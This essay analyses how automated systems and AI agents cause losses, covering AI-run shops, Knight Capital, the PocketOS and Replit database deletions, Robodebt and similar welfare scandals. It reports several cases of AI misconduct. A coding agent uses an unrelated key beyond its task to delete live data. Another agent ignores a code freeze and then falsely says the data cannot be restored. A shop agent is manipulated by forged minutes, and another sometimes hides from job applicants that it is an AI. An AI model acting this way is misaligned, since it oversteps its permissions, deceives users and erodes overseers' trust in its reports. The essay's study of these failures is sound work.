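The version with a chief executive agent failed as well. According to the Journal, a reporter gave Claudius a PDF that supposedly proved the business was a public-benefit company devoted to the staff's enjoyment. She also gave it forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the chief executive's powers and all for-profit sales. The chief executive's authority existed only in text that the agents read, so other text could override it. A limit enforced by the payment system would have applied whether or not the agents accepted the documents.

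The reporters' PDF was the same kind of attack as the forged invoices and fake instructions from the boss that criminals already send to clerks. Few office shops have customers as determined as the reporters, but a firm whose agents read outside email should expect similar attempts.

### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Market opened on 10 April 2026 in Cow Hollow, an expensive shopping district. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna, which at first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, prices and opening hours, found painters for the interior, and managed the shop through email, a phone line and security cameras.

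Luna also hired the staff. It advertised the jobs and held about 20 video interviews with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI, but it did tell one who remarked that she couldn't see its face. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay.

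Luna made ordering mistakes early on. It bought candles in so many shapes and scents that they became the shop's best-known feature. It also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, adds that mistakes in the staff rota closed the shop for several days.

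Andon Labs had similar trouble at a café it opened in Stockholm, run by another agent, Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When staff objected, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded.

Luna was too lenient as a manager. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged training but went no further for months. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its notes for its own rules and reconsider. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. In July another employee opened the shop 91 minutes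 late, and Luna recorded "no issue". Andon Labs also had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law.

Luna had predicted a profit within three months. After five months, about $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts revenue at about $20,000 and the cost of the AI model at roughly the same. That revenue works out to about $130 a day. Luna had calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

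The true loss is probably larger than $40,000. The shop took in $20,000 and has $60,000 left, so it can have spent only about $60,000. But five months' rent was $37,500, and two full-time clerks at $22 an hour would have cost about another $38,000, before stock or AI fees. Andon Labs is therefore probably paying some bills from outside the budget.

It is also unclear how much of the shop Luna runs. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, Andon Market states that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum, in an interview quoted by Slashdot, that he felt he was almost running the store himself alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignored its instructions to check something in the back, because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also kept asking him to remove an electrical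 cover that it had mistaken for a loose coaster. If the clerks quietly correct such mistakes, an agent without them would do worse than Luna's accounts suggest.

### The beer game

None of these shops sits inside a larger supply chain, where one firm's orders become the next firm's demand. Researchers study such chains with the beer game, invented at MIT in the 1960s. A retailer orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor, and the distributor from a factory, and deliveries take weeks. The four players try to keep their combined costs low, but normally only the retailer sees what customers buy.

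Small changes in demand can turn into huge swings further up the chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect. Suppose bottled water sales have been steady at 100 cases a week and rise to 110. Every firm replaces what it has just sold and tries to hold four weeks of expected sales in stock:

order = latest sales + 4 × change in expected weekly sales

If the retailer expects sales to stay at 110, it orders 110 + 4 × 10 = 150 cases. The wholesaler's sales then jump from 100 to 150, so it orders 150 + 4 × 50 = 350. The table continues the calculation up the chain and compares three ways of improving it.

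| How firms forecast sales | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the latest week | 150 | 350 | 1,350 | 6,350 |
| From a four-week average | 120 | 140 | 180 | 260 |
| From customer sales, which all can see | 150 | 190 | 230 | 270 |
| From a four-week average of customer sales | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |

Nobody in this example panics or miscalculates. The swings come from the formula, and a better formula removes most of them.

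*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) notes that many human players forget about goods they have ordered but not yet received. A player who is 40 cases short and must wait three weeks for delivery may order 40 each week and end up with 120. The vending agents made the opposite mistake by counting goods as delivered before they arrived.

In *EnterpriseBench* (2026), a language model plays the game's retailer for 25 rounds, while formulas run the other three firms. Demand jumps from 100 to 400 units in the second week, orders take a week to reach the supplier, and goods take two weeks to arrive. These delays make planning hard, but the retailer sees customer demand directly, so the model never has to guess it from another firm's exaggerated orders.

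Other studies use language models as stand-ins for people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats a 2006 experiment in which letting people see each other's stock reduced swings but did not eliminate them. Models play as 11 four-firm teams over 48 weeks, with and without the shared information. As the title indicates, models can predict such effects while missing how widely people's behaviour varies. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) uses models to represent players who think ahead to different degrees. This kind of research needs models that hoard as people do, even though such models would be a poor choice to run a warehouse.

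For a firm considering an agent, a well-chosen formula is a better benchmark than human players, who are known to play this game badly. The formula costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same order for the same inputs. An agent is worth paying for if it can use information that the formula can't, such as an email about a broken bottling line, and still order as consistently.

### Which failures have shrunk

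AI agents now lose track of the facts much less often in simulations. In early 2025 every model had runs that failed, often within weeks. The best models now trade profitably through a simulated year, even with suppliers designed to be unreliable. Real shops have more to keep track of, and Luna still lost track of its own attendance policy. A calendar reminder would probably have prevented that, so better tools could prevent some of the remaining errors.

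Agents have also become better at handling ordinary haggling. When a reporter asked Luna for a discount on a candle, it refused, according to NBC News (2026). Claudius's second version could also resist many requests for discounts, but it still fell for organised deception involving forged meeting minutes. Newer models are not always harder to exploit. Backlist reports that Opus 4.8 scored below its predecessor on the vending test, partly because other agents could take advantage of it.

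Most wrong numbers came from agents failing to look something up, not from arithmetic errors. Claudius sold cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without checking the cost, and a screen that displayed the cost helped fix this. Agents have improved less at judging how much to buy and what to charge. An order for a thousand toilet-seat covers was strange for a shop with two employees, and Luna charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

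Pursuing the stated goal against its intent is the only kind of failure that has become more prominent as models improved. An agent that can barely keep a machine stocked isn't capable of organising a cartel. But this failure declined with Opus 4.8 and returned with Fable 5, which suggests that training matters as well as ability. The setting matters too, because Luna was running on Fable 5 when it excused the employee who opened 91 minutes late. The same model was lenient with staff in one business and fixed prices in another, so a firm can't assume that an agent that behaved well in one role will behave well in the next.

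Demonstrations like these may make agents look clumsier than they are. Journalists write about tungsten cubes and exploding eggs rather than correct orders of crisps, and many of the customers were trying to cause trouble. If Luna makes 30 decisions a day, it made about 4,500 in five months, and 45 blunders would be only 1 per cent of them. Andon Labs has reasons to advertise both the mishaps and the agents' promise, because it gains from the publicity and now offers the software behind its shops to other businesses.

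The accounts are harder to distort in this way, because they include every sale and not just the memorable ones. The shop has lost money so far, but new shops run by people often do too in their first months. A second shop nearby with the same budget and a human manager would make it much easier to tell how much of the loss Luna caused.

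## How small faults become large losses

Luna's thousand toilet-seat covers cost its owners little, because one shop bought them once. A similar mistake can ruin a firm if software repeats it thousands of times before anyone can stop it, if the software's login allows serious damage, or if many organisations rely on the same system. A rough estimate of the loss is

loss ≈ harmful actions per hour × hours until someone stops them × harm from each action

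Suppose a clerk starts paying every invoice twice. She handles 20 an hour, each duplicate costs the firm $100, and a colleague notices after two hours, so the firm loses $4,000. Software with the same fault that handles 20,000 invoices an hour would cost the firm $4 million in that time. To keep the loss to $4,000, someone would have to stop the software within about seven seconds.

### Speed: Knight Capital

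Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million through a fault in ordinary rule-based software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US stock market regulator, the SEC, describes what happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The fault was in a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature of this program, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. If Power Peg ran again, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

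In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code used the same flag, a yes-or-no marker that tells the program which feature to run, as the old Power Peg code. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. The flag now started the new feature on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

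Knight had a chance to notice the fault before trading began. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server kept sending orders for trades it had already completed. Staff looked for the cause while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, so those servers began running Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

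That is about 1,500 trades a second, with an average loss of $115 each. A person making one such trade a minute would have lost about $5,000 in the same time. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they built up at an even rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second, so even an employee who spotted the problem immediately would have been too late to enforce the limit.

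The SEC concluded that a second technician's check of the update could have prevented the event. Knight also had no control that compared the orders entering the program with those leaving it, which would have shown 212 going in and millions coming out. These omissions are easier to see afterwards, but Knight had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. This was the kind of medium-sized failure that Christiano fears society may never get as a warning, but Knight fixed only that particular problem and didn't ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

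Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, according to the SEC (2013), on top of its trading losses.

### When programs react to one another

Automated systems can also cause large losses when each of them works as its owner intended. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and shares.

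A large investor wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it used a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of similar size had taken the same investor more than five hours.

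That afternoon, high-speed trading programs were quickly selling one another contracts they had just bought, so high trading volume did not mean, as it usually does, that there were plenty of buyers. In one 14-second period the programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a normal minute, so the investor's program sells 900 in the next. If other programs pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 40,000 in a minute, it will sell 3,600, even though no new buyer has arrived.

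Selling by one program increased selling by others, so the harmful actions didn't come at a fixed rate, and a delay in stopping them was more expensive than the simple formula suggests. The crash ended after the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. Exchanges later introduced automatic pauses for individual shares too.

People still disagree about how much the investor's program contributed. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, emphasised in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit and that bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day. In 2015 US authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. But *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko and colleagues, 2017) supports the point that automated trading rules that worked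 on an ordinary day did harm when everyone wanted to sell. It found that the most active high-speed traders didn't change their trading pattern as prices fell.

### Permissions: the PocketOS deletion

A single action can do as much damage as thousands if the software's login allows it. In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles.

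PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found that a login credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It searched for a key that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that key to manage web domains, but it could also delete storage. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system deleted the live data and its attached backups in nine seconds, without asking for confirmation.

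Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two versions agree about the command but differ on other points.

| | Crane's first account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| The key | Railway had no way to limit what a key could do | Narrower keys existed, but the set-up process didn't make the choice clear |
| The backups | Deleted with the data, leaving a copy three months old | Offsite copies survived, though the deletion made backups look unavailable |
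| Recovery | Railway had no answer after 30 hours | Railway recovered all the data |

The accounts of the recovery differ mainly because they describe different times. Crane published his on Saturday 25 April, after restoring the three-month-old copy. According to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), he reported the next day that Railway's chief executive had recovered the data within 30 minutes of learning about the problem. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, still lists significant data loss. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) describes the recovered copy only as a more recent backup, so a few of the latest records may have been missing.

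The deletion seems to have happened on Friday 24 April. Leib's article implies that it happened on the Saturday, but Crane wrote of a Friday afternoon and of the day after 23 April.

Each side seems to be partly right about the key. Abdelwahab lists keys restricted to one project or one environment, and a key restricted to the staging environment should not have been able to delete live data. But he doesn't describe an ordinary key restricted to one kind of action, such as managing domains, which is what Crane needed.

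Railway had also seen the danger before, when another customer lost a database through the same command on 13 April and asked for help in a support thread titled *Postgres volume lost*. An employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, although customers who deleted storage through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour period to commands sent by software (*Changelog #0288*, 2026).

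The agent was not solely to blame, since a person with the same key could have deleted the same data. Crane accepted that PocketOS was wrong to keep such a key on a computer. But an employee who had a login problem in a test system would probably have asked a colleague before searching unrelated files for another key. Abdelwahab argues that agents are more likely to stray from their instructions and have little sense of how much damage an action could cause. Railway has an interest in that explanation, but it fits the events.

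In the formula's terms, there was only one harmful action, and nobody could have intervened in nine seconds. But the harm grew with time. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at their counters and no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping them rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Once its chief executive got involved, Railway restored the data in only half an hour, so most of the disruption came from the wait before that.

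### Replit, and why an apology is not an explanation

A similar deletion had happened nine months earlier, in July 2025, with Replit's agent, which builds software from plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing it. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes.

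The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to change the database. Lemkin complained that he had no way to enforce a freeze, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced that the company was automatically separating test databases from live ones.

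The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he couldn't restore it. He tried anyway, and the restoration worked. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's documentation, restoring an earlier version covered database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently.

Both agents also produced long apologies. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked. The PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane presented this reply as a written confession. The Verge advised more caution in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, because some details of the incident came from the chatbot itself.

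When a user asks an agent why it deleted a database, the model answers from a text that contains the instructions, the command and the question, but no record of the internal calculations that produced the command. A different model given the same text could write an equally remorseful apology for a deletion it hadn't made.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether such explanations reveal the causes of a model's answers. They gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. The study used models that are now old and examined explanations written before the answer, rather than apologies written afterwards. It still shows that a model can write a sensible reason that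 leaves out what influenced its answer.

Parts of an agent's apology may be true. The PocketOS agent's instructions did forbid destructive commands, but investigators can confirm that by reading them. The apology is the only evidence that the agent guessed. A better way to find the cause is to recreate the situation and run the agent many times, changing one thing at a time. If it deletes the volume in 30 of 100 runs without a label, but in only 2 of 100 when the volume is labelled "live customer data", the missing label probably mattered.

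This problem also affects larger companies and other kinds of tool. In 2026, agents that AI companies were testing reached external computer systems without authorisation.

### Copying: the same mistake everywhere

A fault can also spread because many organisations use the same system. Suppose 100 freight firms each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious software failure in a given year. If each runs different software and the failures are independent, an average of one firm will fail each year, and the chance that ten or more fail is less than one in a million. If all 100 share one system that fails for everyone, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all fail together. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but when one firm fails alone, the other 99 can carry its goods.

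Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) call this kind of shared dependence "algorithmic monoculture" in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*. They show that it can make decisions worse even if the system never breaks down and is more accurate than the people it replaces.

Their model has firms choosing among job candidates. Take a small version with two firms and three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its ranking. If both use people, they get two independent rankings, but if both use the software, they get the same one. The chance of each ranking falls with the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order:

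chance of a ranking ∝ q^(pairs in the wrong order)

With q = 0.5 for people and 0.46 for the software, people rank the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the software does so 60 per cent of the time. The average value of the person each firm hires is:

| Choices | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both use people | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| Only A uses software | 63.8 | 61.4 |
| Both use software | 61.8 | 61.8 |

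As at the port, both firms have a reason to adopt the software, and both end up slightly worse off. A strong candidate whom one firm underrates may still impress the other if they rank candidates independently, but with a shared ranking the same mistake counts against the candidate at both. The best candidate gets no job 12.7 per cent of the time when both firms use the software and 11.6 per cent when both use people.

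The trap is much weaker than the one at the port, though. The firms lose only about half a per cent of the value of their hires, and both would be better off with software that put the best candidate first slightly more than 61 per cent of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such cases can occur, but not that they are common or cause large losses.

Their argument also depends on how similar the systems are. A firm that buys language models from different companies may still find that they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared results from more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company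 or with the same design had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

Some of this similarity may come from faulty tests. If the answer key is wrong on a question, two good models will both answer correctly, and the researchers will count their answers as a shared mistake. This affects accurate models most, because errors in the key make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes. But Kim and colleagues also found correlated judgements when models screened job applications.

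Shared errors matter to a firm that uses one model to check another. Suppose two models each get 4 per cent of 20,000 invoices a year wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 32 invoices. If the second model is wrong on half of the invoices that the first gets wrong, the number rises to 400. The firm can't tell from the 60 per cent figure which case it is in, because that figure counts only questions that both models got wrong. To find out, it would need to compare the two models' errors on its own invoices.

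### The Amazon outage

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, showed how widely one failure can spread. It involved conventional automation rather than AI. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* begins with DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services rely on. Those services find it by looking up its name in the internet's directory of addresses, and automated software keeps its entry up to date.

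One program regularly drew up a new list of addresses, and three copies of a second program worked separately to put the latest list into use. Amazon ran three copies so that the system would survive if one broke down. That night one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, another copy installed a much newer list. The slow copy then replaced that list with its older one. Moments later, the faster copy ran a routine clean-up that deleted lists many versions out of date, including the one the slow copy had just put into use.

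This left the database's main address in northern Virginia with no entry. The automation couldn't repair it, so engineers had to correct it by hand. Extra copies protect against one machine breaking down, but here the copies together caused the failure, even though each followed its own rules.

The database recovered in less than three hours, but the wider disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. During the outage, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When the database came back, this system became overloaded as it attempted to reconnect to all of them at once. Later, automatic health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, marked some of them as faulty and took working capacity out of service. Both systems were meant to restore or protect the service but prolonged the disruption, as Knight's staff did when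 they removed the new code.

Unrelated companies failed on the same morning because they depended on the same Amazon region. Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was among those that stopped working for hours. Their choice may still have been reasonable, since Amazon's servers may well fail less often than ones a small firm runs itself, and a shared system can be repaired for everyone at once. But each firm compares only its own average reliability and has little reason to consider what happens if all of them fail together.

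### A slower case: Zillow's home-buying programme

Losses can build up over months if nobody stops the decisions that cause them. Zillow, an American property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought homes, made small repairs and resold them. It relied on machine-learning models to predict what each home would sell for a few months later. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes, then reduced their recorded value by $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to get back. That November, Zillow said it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

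The same formula describes the losses at both Zillow and Knight. The average loss per action in each case is the total loss divided by the number of actions, so these averages illustrate the formula but do not test it.

| | Knight Capital | Zillow Offers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 4 million trades | 9,680 home purchases |
| Time | 45 minutes | Three months |
| Average loss per action | $115 | $31,000 |
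| Total loss | $460 million | $304 million |

Zillow bought about 105 homes a day, which left plenty of time for people to step in. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices and said the company's forecasts had missed in both directions by more than it had thought possible.

A company that buys homes can lose money even if its price forecasts are right on average. Suppose every home is worth $300,000, and half of the company's offers are $20,000 too high while the other half are $20,000 too low. If 60 per cent of owners accept the high offers and 20 per cent accept the low ones, the company will overpay for three-quarters of the homes it buys. Across all its purchases, it will overpay by an average of $10,000 per home. It can allow for this by lowering all its offers, but it will then buy fewer homes.

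The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that Zillow's managers, worried about falling behind their rival Opendoor, had tried to buy more houses by raising offers above the prices that the software and the company's own analysts suggested. If so, part of the loss came from a decision to grow quickly, and a better forecast would not have prevented all of it.

Opendoor also used software to price homes and did not suffer a comparable loss that autumn, which suggests that Zillow's own choices mattered. But Opendoor lost $928 million in the third quarter of 2022, when the housing market turned. Software that prices thousands of homes from similar data can be wrong about all of them at once, so buying more homes doesn't spread that risk. To divide Zillow's loss between the model and its managers, researchers would need the software's original estimate for each home, the offer Zillow made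 and the eventual sale price. The gap between the estimate and the sale price would measure the model's error, and the gap between the estimate and the offer would show what managers had added.

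## Automated decisions about people in welfare and health care

Zillow closed its home-buying business within months because it was losing its own money. A welfare agency gets no such warning when it demands repayment from someone who owes nothing. The recipient may know the demand is wrong, but the mistake appears in the agency's accounts as money recovered. Several systems with this weakness ran for years, and nearly all of them used fixed rules or older predictive models rather than language models.

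### How Robodebt turned months without work into debt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits, which began with trials in 2015 and ran until 2019. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to demand evidence, reported on it in July 2023. According to the Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the government adopted the scheme as part of a package it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from comparing the income people declared to the welfare department with the income their employers reported to the tax office.

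The department had made such comparisons for years. Each year, compliance officers investigated the 20,000 or so most suspicious cases. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for detailed pay records. The new scheme aimed to act on 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, with as few officers as possible. Recipients now had to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, or the system didn't accept their explanation, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given and calculated a debt from the result.

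But the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, and claims a benefit only while she is out of work. The benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
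| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$125 |
| Alleged overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

The software would calculate that she owed 13 × 425 = A$5,525, and the scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty, even though she owed nothing. Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but unemployment benefits are mostly for people whose earnings stop and start. Employers also only had to state which financial year someone had worked in, so three months of wages could be averaged over twelve.

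Even a truthful reply could produce a false debt. The first letter asked people to confirm their employer's name and their total earnings. Many did because the total was correct, and they had no warning that the software would then average it.

### Why it lasted four years

In the 2015 trials, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. The letters concerned payments up to five years old and often went to former addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. The department's website had told recipients to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. By late January 2017, the software had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online process.

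When the agency removed the compliance officer, it also lost its best source of corrections. An officer who called the employer would have learned that the job ended in December. The software accounted for this only if the recipient could prove it, and it counted a missing reply as agreement, so the records did not distinguish an undisputed false debt from a real one. In September 2016 the department went from a final trial of about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. Its officers had previously reviewed that many cases in a year.

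Missing feedback explains only the first few months of the error. Software made it easy to repeat, but people chose to continue after they had been told about it. By January 2017 newspapers had reported many demonstrably wrong debts, and the country's main welfare charity body had written to the minister explaining the averaging error. The government's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not fit the law. Members of the appeals tribunal cancelled debts for the same reason, but the department fixed only those cases, didn't appeal and went on averaging. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018 a law firm sent draft advice that the method was not permissible, and officials left it as a draft. The Commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

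Federal Court challenges by two recipients finally forced the government to act in 2019. In September, its senior lawyer advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence, and in November the government stopped relying on it alone. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

Estimates of how many people the scheme affected depend on who is counted. At the press conference on the report (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*), the prime minister said 526,000 people had unlawful debts, while his minister cited 433,000 identified in court. The prime minister also quoted the Commission's figures, which show that the scheme cost A$971 million to run and wind back and saved A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million. AAP reports that it was meant to save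 A$4.7 billion, which probably includes later extensions.

Those accounts leave out the distress, including that of two young men whose mothers told the Commission about their deaths by suicide. They also predate most of the compensation, including a further A$475 million that the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The firm in the invoice cost comparison paid for its own mistakes, but here the recipients paid for the government's until lawsuits shifted part of the cost back to it.

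### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

A similar averaging error led Michigan's unemployment agency to accuse people of fraud. Its system, MiDAS, replaced a 30-year-old mainframe in October 2013. Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) lists better customer service and more accurate data among the system's official aims. The agency also wanted the software to decide as much of each claim as possible, according to a federal appeals court's 2023 ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*.

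An earlier ruling in the same case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2018), reports that, according to the claimants, MiDAS spread a worker's quarterly income evenly over every week of the quarter. Someone who earned $1,300 a week for five weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, so her truthful report of no income in the last eight weeks would seem dishonest.

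MiDAS sent people it flagged for possible fraud a multiple-choice questionnaire, with questions such as whether they had intentionally given false information. Certain answers, or a failure to reply, led to a finding of fraud. The claimants alleged that people had ten days to respond, that the questionnaires often went to dormant online accounts, and that the penalty was four times the benefit. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 would owe $10,000, made up of the original $2,000 and an $8,000 penalty.

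Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that the state checked some of them and found 93 per cent of those were wrong. The agency then reviewed every unappealed fraud penalty from the period, and Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

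| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency therefore reversed about 44,000 findings. It said that in most of these cases people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. If so, the 93 per cent is the rate of false fraud accusations, not the share of people who owed nothing. Those accusations were still serious, because someone could be charged a fourfold penalty for an honest mistake.

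The table also contradicts the claimants' allegation that MiDAS made every fraud finding until August 2015. Investigators took part in more than a third of these cases and seem to have prevented some errors, although the software may also have sent them the stronger cases. Nearly half of the findings they were involved in were still overturned.

Appealing was slow and difficult. The backlog passed 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016), and claimants alleged that the agency left more than 90 per cent of calls about appeals unanswered. The state auditor found that judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8 per cent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

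The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and two years later was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan now bans findings based only on computer-identified mismatches. In 2023 the appeals court granted two supervisors immunity from the last four plaintiffs' claims because the evidence showed that those four had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money.

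### The Dutch benefit scandal had two separate causes

The Dutch tax authority used a model trained on earlier applications to score new claims for childcare benefit, and officials then examined the claims with the highest scores. From 2013, this screening was part of an anti-fraud campaign that was supposed to pay for itself. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the country's data protection regulator found that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory.

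The model influenced whom officials investigated, but what parents owed depended on how officials and judges read the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, and those who couldn't prove they had paid their full share lost the entire benefit. If a family received €10,000 and couldn't account for €300 of its own share, officials would demand the whole €10,000 back. If they decided the family had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they could also refuse it an ordinary repayment plan. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that arranged the childcare.

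If officials had not used the model, they would have picked families in some other way, and the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined many of them. The model would still have subjected foreign parents to more checks without that rule, but a parent with a missing receipt would have owed a few hundred euros. The scandal is therefore weaker evidence about the accuracy of risk models than people often assume, but it does show how much harm a model can do when it sends people into a procedure that punishes small mistakes severely.

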